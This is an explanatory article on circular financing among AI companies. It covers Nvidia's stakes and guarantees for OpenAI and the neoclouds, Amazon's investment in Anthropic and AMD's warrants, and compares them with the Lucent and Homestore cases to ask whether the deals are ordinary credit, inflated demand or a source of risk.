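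Companies were helping customers pay for their products long before AI. Carmakers do something similar, known as vendor financing, when they lend drivers the price of a car. In the AI industry, the sums are larger, the customers are few, and the help often comes as shares or guarantees instead of loans.

### How common the loops are

In the BIS bulletin *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Zhang (2026) measured how much AI firms invested in each other between 2021 and 2025. Other AI firms provided 55.2% of the investment that AI firms received, but only 28.7% of what AI firms invested, by value, went to other AI firms.

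An investment by one AI firm in another is circular only if the two also trade with each other. Zhang found a supply relationship in only 16.1% of these deals, but those deals made up 46.4% of the total value. The average circular deal was therefore about four and a half times as large as the average non-circular one. Together, these figures suggest that about a quarter of the money AI firms raised came from a company that was also their supplier or customer.

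The true share could be higher. According to The Next Web (2026), the BIS complained in its annual report that companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly, so researchers may miss some supply contracts. Zhang's data also end in 2025, before some of the largest deals, and would not include guarantees, which are not investments.

In 2023, before the current round of deals, large technology companies supplied 33% of the capital that AI firms raised and 67% of the funding for generative AI start-ups, according to *Unpacking the AI supply chain*.

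### A loop in numbers

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer in return for shares, and the customer spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back, so its cash falls by $3 billion. It reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit, and it owns the shares.

| Billions of dollars | Just after the sale | If the shares double | If the shares become worthless |
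|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cash | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Value of the shares | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Overall gain or loss | +7 | +17 | −3 |
| Gross profit reported on the sale | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gain or loss reported on the shares | 0 | +10 | −10 |

The $7 billion profit is the value of the shares minus the cost of making the chips, and the chipmaker can't turn it into cash until someone buys the shares or the customer pays dividends. If the customer fails, the chipmaker has in effect given away chips that cost it $3 billion to make. The revenue and gross profit stay in the accounts for the year of the sale, and the $10 billion loss on the shares appears later, on a different line.

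The worst case is a $3 billion loss on the $10 billion investment if nobody else wanted the chips. If another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, the chipmaker could have made $7 billion without taking any risk, so a failed loop leaves it $10 billion worse off than that sale would have. The loop is therefore cheapest for a supplier with spare chips and expensive for one that sells everything it makes.

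The chipmaker's cost also rises if the customer spends some of the money elsewhere. If the customer buys only $6 billion of chips, which cost $1.8 billion to make, and spends the other $4 billion on buildings and salaries, the chipmaker reports $4.2 billion of gross profit but has $5.8 billion less cash. That $5.8 billion is its loss if the shares then become worthless.

The customer gets its chips without borrowing, but its existing owners give up part of the company. If the $10 billion bought a tenth of the shares, the deal values the company at $100 billion. The chipmaker can afford to accept a higher valuation than an ordinary investor could, because it earns back $7 billion of its investment as gross profit on the chips and an ordinary investor would not make that profit.

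The invented profit margin is close to that of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the three months to 25 October 2026, so each dollar of sales cost it about 25 cents. Its investments have also already added to its profits. According to its August results, net income in the quarter to April 2026 was $58.3 billion under standard accounting rules and $45.5 billion on its own adjusted measure. Much of the gap probably came from gains on shares in other companies, which Nvidia usually leaves out of the adjusted figure.

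### Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI

The best-known circular deal began as a plan for a supplier to buy shares in its customer. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Companies measure data centers by the electrical power they use, and one gigawatt would supply about 700,000 homes. Letters of intent are usually not binding.

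Commentators nonetheless soon treated the plan as part of the industry's finances. Two weeks later, Semafor's *Circular investment deals by major AI companies spark ‘bubble’ fears* (2025) listed it alongside a $20 billion fundraising by Elon Musk's xAI. Part of that money came from Nvidia, and investors expected xAI to spend it on Nvidia chips.

In its November 2025 results, Nvidia listed a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts for OpenAI among the highlights, but gave no sum for the investment. The market was still waiting on Nvidia at the end of the year, according to Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. The following month, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said a $100 billion investment was probably not going to happen.

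By July Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a data center in southern Ohio and, separately, financing for OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Nvidia's shares fell by 4.5% on the morning the news came out, and the price of insurance against a default on its bonds jumped. In August Nvidia signed a guarantee less than half as large, which covered only the first part of the Ohio campus.

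| Date | Arrangement | Largest sum | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Letter of intent: Nvidia to buy OpenAI shares in stages | $100 billion | Gave way to the $30 billion investment |
| February 2026 | Nvidia's part of OpenAI's funding round | $30 billion | Agreed |
| July 2026 | Talks on a guarantee for the Ohio data center | $250 billion | Became the smaller August guarantee |
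| July 2026 | Talks on financing OpenAI's chip purchases | $350 billion | Not among the guarantees Nvidia reported for October |
| August 2026 | Guarantee for the Ohio data center | $105 billion | Signed; no payments by 25 October |
| August 2026 | Nvidia's investment in the Ohio developer | $1.5 billion | Agreed |

The plans and talks add up to $700 billion, although some replaced others. The agreed deals come to at most $136.5 billion, and Nvidia may never have to pay the $105 billion guarantee. Nvidia's balance sheet gives a single total for its stakes in unlisted companies, so it doesn't show how much of the $30 billion had reached OpenAI by a given date.

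Anyone adding up circular deals from news reports should therefore check which stage each has reached. Nvidia said in August that a more recent plan, for $500 billion of third-party financing, was subject to definitive agreements.

### A cloud company's stake in a model developer

Amazon, the largest cloud company, rents out computing power and owns part of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* notes that the investment required Anthropic to use Amazon's cloud. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years.

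Amazon's investment could reach $33 billion, about a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, so this arrangement is much less circular than the invented example, in which the chipmaker supplied all the money for the purchase. The money also returns more slowly. A chipmaker books a sale when it delivers the chips, whereas a cloud company earns rent over several years and has to pay for data centers before the rent comes in.

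Google is in a similar position, since it owns part of Anthropic and also sells it computing power. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in Anthropic, which agreed in return to buy more cloud capacity and chips from them, DW reports. Some of Nvidia's money can return indirectly, because Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing and Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to provide it. A search for companies that invest in their direct customers would miss that part of the loop.

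### Shares as a reward for buying

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, helped OpenAI without paying it cash. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several years, and AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, at one cent each. If OpenAI earns all the shares, it will become one of AMD's biggest shareholders.

OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs the chips. AMD's share price must also reach certain levels, up to $600 for the last stage. OpenAI earns the first warrants with the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026.

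The arrangement works like a rebate. If a customer buys $50 billion of chips and receives warrants that turn out to be worth $15 billion, it has in effect paid $35 billion, and it can sell the shares to help pay for the chips. The supplier's existing shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller fraction of the company afterwards.

But the size of the rebate depends on AMD's share price. 160 million AMD shares are worth $32 billion at $200 each and $96 billion at $600. The share price rose by about 24% on the day of the announcement, so news of the deal raised the value of the shares AMD had promised to OpenAI. If the price stays too low, OpenAI will not receive the last warrants and will have to find more of the money elsewhere.

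AMD risks less cash than a supplier that invests in its customer. If OpenAI had stopped buying after the first gigawatt, AMD would have kept the later warrants. An investor that has already paid for its shares has no such protection.

### Guarantees for computing capacity

A guarantee allows a supplier to help a customer without paying anything upfront. Nvidia has given several to "neoclouds", smaller companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power. CoreWeave, one of the largest, disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy, until April 2032, any CoreWeave computing capacity that other customers didn't take. The agreement was initially worth $6.3 billion.

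Suppose a neocloud can rent out $100 million of computing a year but finds customers for only $80 million. If a chipmaker has agreed to buy whatever goes unsold, it buys the remaining $20 million. If customers take everything, the chipmaker pays nothing. With this agreement, the neocloud can show its lenders that the income is safe, borrow on better terms, and buy more chips.

Nvidia now offers such guarantees more widely. It guarantees neoclouds a minimum payment, according to Colette Kress, its finance chief and now also interim chief executive (Fortune, 2026). *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts Nvidia's future commitments to neoclouds at $32 billion in October 2026. Hudson Labs gives $29 billion for July, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier, for what appears to be the same item. Some of the newer agreements also give Nvidia a share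 of the partner's revenue, so it can profit when a data center is busy, though it can still lose money if the data center is empty.

### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data center

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for a data center campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. The developer is SB Energy, an arm of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which is also one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders. OpenAI has signed a 20-year, 10-gigawatt lease there, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*, though other reports put the whole campus at 8 gigawatts.

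In exchange for its support, Nvidia becomes the exclusive chip supplier (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*). The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). Axios reports that the developer expected a backer like Nvidia to let it borrow more cheaply than it could on OpenAI's credit alone. On a debt of $100 billion, cutting the interest rate by one percentage point saves $1 billion a year.

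Nvidia guarantees the value of the Ohio data centers but has not promised to pay OpenAI's rent, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia called the agreement a residual value guaranty, as reported in The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. The guaranty covers the cost of the site, the buildings and the power supply, but not the chips.

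A simplified example of this type of guarantee shows the difference. Suppose a developer borrows $100 billion to build a campus, and the tenant's rent has paid off $20 billion of the debt when the tenant goes bankrupt. If the campus sells for $80 billion, the lenders are repaid and the guarantor pays nothing. If it sells for only $50 billion, the guarantor pays the missing $30 billion. The guarantor is betting mainly that somebody else will want the campus, which is least likely if the tenant failed because demand for AI had collapsed.

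Nvidia's obligation takes effect in phases as the data centers become ready for use. Kress expected the first phase in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028 (quoted by Jon Peddie Research). After that, Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI makes its lease payments.

In the invented loop, the chipmaker could have guaranteed a $10 billion bank loan to the customer instead of buying its shares. The customer would then have spent the $10 billion on chips, and the chipmaker would have kept $7 billion after production costs.

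| Billions of dollars | Cash after the sale | Overall result if the customer does well | Overall result if the customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares | −3 | +17, if the shares double | −3 |
| Chipmaker guarantees a $10 billion loan | +7 | +7 | −3 |
| Customer pays from its own funds | +7 | +7 | +7 |

The last column assumes that the customer fails before repaying any of the loan and that the chips are worthless by then. In that case, the guarantor and the investor lose the same amount, but only the investor gains if the customer becomes more valuable. In the meantime, the guarantor's accounts look better because it holds $7 billion in cash, while the investor has spent $3 billion. A guarantor may charge a fee or, as Nvidia did in Ohio, get exclusive sales in return.

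### More time to pay

Suppliers also finance customers by giving them longer to pay. Tunguz calculates that Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45 in the quarter before. The figure had stayed between 43 and 46 for the previous eight quarters. Kress attributed the increase to longer payment terms on large agreements with some customers that have strong credit ratings.

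Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion at the end of July, up 55% from $40.7 billion three months earlier, according to the balance sheet on OpenCapital. Sales rose 18% in the same quarter. (Tunguz's figure of 64% is the increase since January.) If customers had still been paying after 45 days, they would have owed about $48 billion, so the longer payment terms gave them roughly $15 billion of extra credit. This is the most ordinary kind of vendor financing, and lending for two months to companies with good credit is much safer than owning shares in an unprofitable one.

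### Nvidia's stakes and guarantees in October 2026

Nvidia's investments in other companies tripled in nine months. The January and April figures below come from Nvidia's quarterly report, and the October figures come from webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026).

| Billions of dollars | Listed companies | Mainly unlisted companies | Total |
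|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 |
| 26 April 2026 | 30.2 | 43.4 | 73.6 |
| 25 October 2026 | 44.2 | 65.5 | 109.7 |

Over those nine months Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov. The total value of its holdings grew by $74.6 billion, so higher valuations probably account for most of the remaining $16.5 billion. The gains have become less reliable. In the latest quarter Nvidia made a net $1.8 billion on its holdings, which includes a $1 billion loss on shares in unlisted companies.

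The $58.1 billion equals about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue over the same nine months. That doesn't mean Nvidia paid for a fifth of its own sales, because some of the money went to companies that don't buy its chips. Kress told analysts in November that Nvidia's suppliers might also need help with capital. Some customers that received money will also have spent part of it on other things.

Nvidia's AI financing guarantees came to $118 billion, up from $108.5 billion in July, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio project accounts for $105 billion of both totals, so the remaining guarantees grew from $3.5 billion to $13 billion in three months. Nvidia would have to pay only if partners defaulted and other conditions were met, and it had paid nothing by 25 October (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of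 Oct. 25* (2026)). The full $118 billion is less than Nvidia would earn in two quarters at its latest quarterly net income of $65.3 billion.

Kress argues that the risk is limited. In August she expected AI developers to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, and she said that if one of them cut its plans, Nvidia could use the equipment for other customers. This is a good answer if a single customer fails, but a weaker one if many cut back together, because the other customers would then have spare computing capacity too.

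James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" to a slowdown, through lower chip sales and the falling value of its stakes. The invented loop leaves out the lost chip sales. If its customer fails, the chipmaker loses $3 billion on the deal itself and every order the customer would have placed afterwards.

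## Is circular AI financing false demand or ordinary credit?

Kisner's warning that Nvidia is exposed twice to a slump is about risk. Other critics say the financing makes demand for chips look stronger than it is, and some compare it with the accounting scandals of the dot-com years. These claims need different evidence. A deal is fraudulent if someone deceives investors about it. It inflates prices if it makes investors pay more for the companies involved than they otherwise would. Even an honest, fully disclosed deal is risky if a slump would cost the participants much more because of it.

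### The case against the deals

The economist Dean Baker thinks Nvidia has paid for a large part of the demand for its own chips. In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, published eight days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, Baker (2026) says that demand will probably drop sharply under a chief executive less willing to finance customers. He sees nothing wrong with a big company investing in a promising start-up that is also a customer. He objects that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, supply much of the money that Anthropic spends on their computing, both directly and because their investment persuades other people to invest.

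The same shares then raise the suppliers' reported profits. Baker estimates that about half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026 came from the rising value of its Anthropic stake. Amazon's share price was 21 times its reported earnings per share, but close to 40 times its earnings per share from its own operations.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) takes a harsher view, arguing that a cloud company helps set the price at which it invests in an AI developer and that later investors treat that price as a minimum. An ordinary investor would press the developer to spend less on computing, but a cloud company earns revenue from that spending. By February 2026 Amazon valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $60.6 billion, using its own models because the shares had no market price.

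CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, warned that the deals can make demand look stronger than it is and distort measures of revenue and value. IDC (2026), a technology research firm, considers the revenue real but says that nobody can cleanly separate it from the investments. Quartz reports that the BIS criticized poor disclosure and said borrowers may pledge the same asset to several lenders. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in September that the circular structure of AI finance could magnify losses.

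These critics have less money at stake than the companies, but they have interests too. Commentators attract readers with alarming predictions, and the public blames a central bank more for missing a crisis than for warning about one that never comes.

### The case for them

Vendor financing is much older than AI, and it is usually legal. Built In, a technology news site, cites the equipment makers that lent to telecom companies in the 1990s. That lending ended badly, but suppliers of cars, aircraft and farm machinery have also lent to their customers for decades without causing a crisis.

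A supplier may know more about its customers than a bank does. Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* argues that Nvidia has an excellent view of where AI is heading and that OpenAI and CoreWeave are fairly good investments for it. Nvidia also knows who else would want the chips if a borrower failed. Zhang concedes that stakes between AI firms can help them secure supplies and overcome gaps in information.

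A supplier also has a less reassuring reason to lend where a bank would not. Suppose a customer wants to borrow $100 for chips that cost $30 to make, and there is a 20% chance that it will repay nothing. A bank charging 8% interest expects to get back about $86 and refuses. Even without charging interest, the chipmaker expects to get back $80 for chips that cost it $30, so it gains $50 on average, provided it couldn't have sold them to someone else for cash. The chipmaker would break even if 70% of such borrowers defaulted, while the bank would break even if about 7% did. The loan makes sense for the chipmaker, but it creates a sale that wouldn't have happened if the customer had needed a bank loan.

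Defenders add that most of Nvidia's sales don't depend on its money. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, or 52% of its total revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Another group, which includes both ordinary businesses and the smaller cloud companies that rely most on Nvidia's help, bought $47.5 billion. But the largest cloud companies rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of their orders depend on how long those developers can keep raising money.

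The bank UBS defended the deals by arguing that AI customers commit money in stages as projects progress, whereas telecom companies made fixed commitments. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* also estimated that the four biggest technology companies would have $203 billion of cash left in 2025 after their capital spending. This defence has since weakened, because companies issued about $450 billion of AI-related bonds by early September 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Lee cites.

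Nvidia has responded to the criticism by bringing in outside lenders. Under the $500 billion plan it announced in August, financial firms such as Apollo and BlackRock would provide the money. *젠슨 황 떠난 엔비디아, 5000억달러 'AI 금융' 유지 전망* (황, 2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia would guarantee at most 25%, which would still be up to $125 billion if the plan were fully used. Nvidia earns money from the chips and the financial firms from the loans, so neither is a neutral judge. Morningstar's analysts state that they own no shares in the companies they discuss.

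### Lucent and Nortel

Congress opened American local telephone service to competition in 1996, and many new companies set out to build networks before they had much revenue. Lucent, which had been AT&T's equipment business, lent them money to buy its equipment. By 2000 it had agreed to lend customers about $8 billion, or roughly a quarter of its annual sales.

Winstar, one of these customers, used radio links to provide telephone and internet service to office buildings. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar owed Lucent over $700 million when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, soon after Lucent refused to lend it more.

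The loans were public and lawful, but Lucent misused the power they gave it over Winstar. A bankruptcy court found that Lucent had made Winstar buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report more revenue. A bankrupt company can normally recover repayments it made in the 90 days before it filed, but the period is a year if the lender was an insider. The court decided that Lucent had enough control over Winstar to count as an insider, and ordered it to return a repayment of about $188 million from December 2000. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

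In 2004 the SEC accused Lucent of wrongly reporting more than $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year. The agency alleged that Lucent employees had made side promises to customers, including Winstar, to win sales. Lucent paid $25 million without admitting the charges.

Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 financial years. It lost far more in orders when the telecom boom ended, as annual sales in the businesses it kept fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to about $12 billion in 2002.

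Nortel, a Canadian rival, also had to write off loans to telecom companies that failed. In an accounting case about delivery, the SEC alleged that Nortel had reported over $1 billion of revenue too early in 2000, including revenue on equipment still in storage. The company paid $35 million in 2007 to settle that and other charges.

*Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) compared Lucent's lending with $110 billion of investments that Nvidia had planned. Of that, $100 billion was for OpenAI and was later cut to $30 billion, so the comparison needs newer figures. Nvidia's guarantees of up to $118 billion and its $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds total up to $150 billion, about a third of a year's sales at its latest pace. That is a larger share of sales than Lucent had promised to lend. But at its current rate of profit, Nvidia would earn $150 billion in less than nine months, while Lucent,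 at its 2000 rate, would have needed nearly seven years to earn the $8 billion it had promised.

### Homestore, AOL and the capacity swaps

In a round-trip sale, the seller supplies the money for the purchase, and the sale has little or no purpose except to increase reported revenue. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, gives the example of two start-ups that secretly agree to buy equal amounts of advertising on each other's websites. Both report more revenue, neither makes any money, and investors who look only at sales growth may back them.

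Homestore, which ran property listing websites, sent the money through other companies. For example, it might pay a software supplier $5 million more than the software was worth. The supplier would spend $4.5 million of that on advertising with AOL, and AOL would spend $4 million on advertising with Homestore. Homestore would then report $4 million of advertising revenue despite being $1 million poorer. If it recorded the software as an asset and spread the $5 million overpayment over five years, it could report a $3 million profit from these deals in the first year.

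The SEC found that such schemes had inflated Homestore's advertising revenue by $46 million in the first three quarters of 2001, and three executives pleaded guilty to criminal charges. AOL also ran round trips to increase its own revenue. The SEC said AOL gave customers the means to pay for advertising they would not otherwise have bought. Its parent company, Time Warner, paid $300 million in 2005 to settle the SEC's charges without admitting them.

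Telecom companies did something similar with network capacity. IP Carrier's *Uh Oh* (2025) describes swaps in which two carriers sell each other equal amounts of capacity. Suppose each pays the other $100 million for 20 years' use of its cables. A carrier that reports the whole sale at once and spreads the purchase over 20 years shows $100 million of revenue and only $5 million of cost in the first year. Its reported profit rises by $95 million, though it receives no net cash. Over the next 19 years, costs of $5 million a year cancel that profit.

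A capacity swap isn't necessarily a sham, since a carrier with spare cable under the Atlantic may really need capacity in Asia. In 2004 the SEC accused Qwest of fraudulently reporting $3.8 billion of revenue, much of it from one-time sales of capacity and equipment. Qwest paid $250 million without admitting the charges. Penalties were lighter at its rival Global Crossing, which went bankrupt in 2002. Three of its executives paid $100,000 each, also without admitting fault, in a case about what the company had told investors. Global Crossing had spread revenue from capacity sales over the life of the contracts in its official accounts, but counted the cash at once in the unofficial measures it promoted to investors.

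### Money paid to a customer

American accounting rules now make simple round trips harder to hide. A company that pays a customer must subtract the payment from its revenue, unless the customer gives it something separate that is worth the price. Suppose a chipmaker sells chips for $10 billion and pays the same customer $10 billion for shares. If the shares are worth $10 billion, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue. If they are worth only $7 billion, the other $3 billion counts as a discount and the chipmaker reports $7 billion.

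The answer therefore depends on what the shares are worth, which is hard to judge because they aren't publicly traded. In OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon also sells OpenAI cloud computing, Nvidia sells it chips, and a SoftBank company is building it a data center. About 90% of the promised money therefore came from companies that also expect to earn money from OpenAI's spending. Other investors accepted the same valuation, but they put in only about $12 billion and knew that OpenAI's suppliers were ready to support the company, so their agreement is weak evidence that the price was fair.

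AMD's warrants count as a discount under these rules, so their value reduces the revenue AMD reports. The rules generally measure that value on the grant date. If a supplier grants warrants worth $10 billion and they are worth $30 billion when the customer receives the shares, the supplier still subtracts only $10 billion. The reported revenue then makes the deal look better for shareholders than it was.

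Guarantees are even less visible, because a supplier records what a guarantee is worth when it signs, which is usually far less than the most it could have to pay. For example, a 5% chance of paying $30 billion is worth about $1.5 billion. Even if lenders would have refused the customer without the guarantee, the supplier can report the full price of the chips as revenue, minus any part of the guarantee that counts as a discount.

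### How the AI deals compare

| Test | Lucent's loans | Round-trip sales and swaps | AI deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business purpose | Real, but Lucent forced early purchases | Little or none in the fraud cases | Real, since developers need computing |
| Fair price | Credit that banks would not have offered | Homestore overpaid its suppliers | Hard to check for unlisted shares |
| Real delivery | Mostly | Services that buyers often did not want | Chips delivered, though their use is mostly unpublished |
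| Disclosure | Loans public, some side promises hidden | Links between the payments hidden | Deals public, many terms unpublished |
| Accounts | Some revenue reported too early | The seller's own money reported as revenue | Sale reported in full if the shares were worth their price |

The AI deals look most like ordinary credit when judged by business purpose. Morningstar thinks OpenAI would probably buy Nvidia equipment even without Nvidia's investment, and saw no sign that OpenAI has to spend that investment on chips. AOL's customers, by contrast, would not have bought its advertising without AOL's money. The Ohio guarantee is a less clear case because Nvidia became the exclusive chip supplier in return, but the campus will still use the chips.

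Morningstar also considers whether Nvidia could push extra chips onto a customer to meet a sales target, as Lucent did with Winstar. It doubts this is happening, and thinks it would be more plausible if Nvidia owned a large part of OpenAI. Nvidia's $30 billion investment bought about 3.5% of OpenAI. But Lucent controlled Winstar as its lender, not as a shareholder, so a small neocloud that can't borrow without Nvidia's guarantee is more like Winstar than OpenAI is. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity gives it a reason not to overload CoreWeave with chips.

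The case for calling these deals ordinary credit is weakest on disclosure. Smith stresses that illegal round trips depend on secret collusion, and AI companies announce their deals to the press. But they say much less about the terms. Nvidia reports its sales by type of customer without separating out the customers it has funded, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its revenue depends on its own money. They also can't tell how many of the chips that cloud companies buy serve OpenAI and Anthropic, how heavily the financed chips are used, or whether several lenders have a claim on the same chips.

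Even the total of Nvidia's guarantees is in dispute. 황 reports that Bank of America estimated Nvidia had guaranteed about $230 billion by August. In July, Nvidia put its maximum at $108.5 billion. Even after adding the $29 billion Nvidia had committed to neoclouds at that time, the gap is more than $90 billion, which may come from a different definition of a guarantee.

None of this is evidence of fraud. The critics named above don't allege that any AI company has reported a fictitious sale or lied about where the money came from. An undisclosed side promise, like those the SEC alleged at Lucent, would be evidence of fraud, but outsiders would probably learn of one only after a customer had failed.

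### Whether the deals inflate prices

The deals can raise share prices if investors treat a gain on a stake as recurring income. Suppose a supplier earns $10 billion a year from its business and investors value it at 20 times earnings, or $200 billion. It then reports an extra $10 billion in earnings because an AI developer it part-owns has risen in value. Investors who see this as a one-time gain should add about $10 billion to the supplier's value, but those who apply the usual 20 times to its total earnings add $200 billion.

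Amazon's accounts don't show which kind of investor sets its share price. The gain is public, and anyone can subtract it as Baker did, so it inflates Amazon's shares only if many investors overlook it. Investors sometimes react against these deals, as when Nvidia's shares fell on news of the possible $250 billion guarantee.

Later events fit poorly with Grogan's claim that supplier money inflated the value of AI developers. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) lists Anthropic's funding rounds alongside its annualized revenue, which is its sales over the latest month or similar period scaled up to a full year.

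| Anthropic funding round | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | at most 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | over $47 billion | at most 21 |

The valuation rose more slowly than sales, whereas it should have risen faster if supplier money had been driving it. Some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups that also depend on investors' money, so part of Anthropic's revenue could disappear in a slump. Companies also differ in how they count sales made through a cloud provider. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer may report $100 or $80.

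The valuations still require a great deal of growth. Peterson calculates that Anthropic's May valuation makes sense if its revenue reaches $1.47 trillion a year within ten years, assuming that investors want a 15% annual return and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash. With a 10% return and 40% of revenue as free cash, $386 billion is enough. Reasonable investors could choose either set of assumptions, so the calculation can't prove that the price is a bubble. But the valuation depends heavily on the distant future, because about three quarters of the value comes from cash earned after the tenth year.

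### Revenue from customers and promises to suppliers

Whether circular financing ends well depends mostly on how much people outside the loop will pay for AI. Anthropic is the best test because it has published both its sales and its obligations. *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's online tracker of AI deals, reports that Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion of future commitments, nearly all for computing. About half of those commitments fall due before the end of 2030.

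At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so its commitments equal about 13 years of sales. This comparison exaggerates the immediate problem because many of the payments are years away. If about $447 billion fell due evenly between October 2026 and the end of 2030, Anthropic would have to pay about $105 billion a year.

| Average annual revenue to the end of 2030 | Share needed for these commitments |
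|---|---|
| $68 billion, the current pace | 154% |
| $120 billion | 88% |
| $195 billion, about what Anthropic reportedly forecasts for 2028 | 54% |

Anthropic therefore can't pay for the computing it has ordered unless its sales keep growing quickly or investors make up the difference. Its revenue has grown fast enough to make the forecast believable. It would also need the computing to grow, since a company that doesn't reserve capacity may have nothing to sell. Customers paid Anthropic more in one quarter than the $13 billion Amazon had put in since 2023, which is good evidence that supplier money isn't the main source of demand.

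The danger is that Anthropic's customers can leave more easily than Anthropic can get out of its infrastructure contracts. Peterson notes that many large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts. An earlier Reuters report put Anthropic's infrastructure obligations at at least $518 billion, with about 80% payable whether or not it used the capacity. If the same share applies to the $895 billion, Anthropic owes about $716 billion regardless of use. If Anthropic failed, Amazon and Google would lose money on their shares and lose the computing sales they had expected.

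OpenAI depends more on investors. In March 2026, it reported revenue of about $2 billion a month. According to Peterson, the *Financial Times* described a private presentation projecting that from 2026 to 2030 OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in. Nvidia's $30 billion would cover about 11% of that, so most of the money would have to come from other sources.

Some of them are SoftBank's bondholders. SoftBank sent OpenAI $10 billion on 1 October, and Lee traces that money to bonds SoftBank had sold in September. These bondholders lent to a Japanese investment company, but their repayment depends partly on how many people pay for ChatGPT.

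### How the deals add to the risk

The claim that the deals are risky has the best support. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS study, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions and commit too much money too early. In this model, debt and circular financing make a bust more likely, one company's failure can spread to the others, and only strong productivity gains from AI can sustain the boom. The model is fitted to company accounts and deals, so it shows how a bust could happen but doesn't prove that AI revenue will disappoint.

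Nvidia also has commitments to its own suppliers, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October, secwatch.observer reports. That is about ten months of sales at the latest pace. In a slump, Nvidia might have to pay for parts it couldn't use just as its customers defaulted and its stakes lost value. Lucent's experience suggests that the lost sales would do the most harm.

Neoclouds could be in trouble much sooner. Huang's resignation didn't cancel Nvidia's guarantees, because the company signed them. But Gioino (2026), in *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'*, reports doubts about their current value and says that neoclouds have the most to lose. Erica Spear, a credit analyst at JPMorgan, told Reuters that she didn't expect existing contracts to change but that new deals could take longer or cost more. Neoclouds that have to refinance their debt every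 few years will need new deals.

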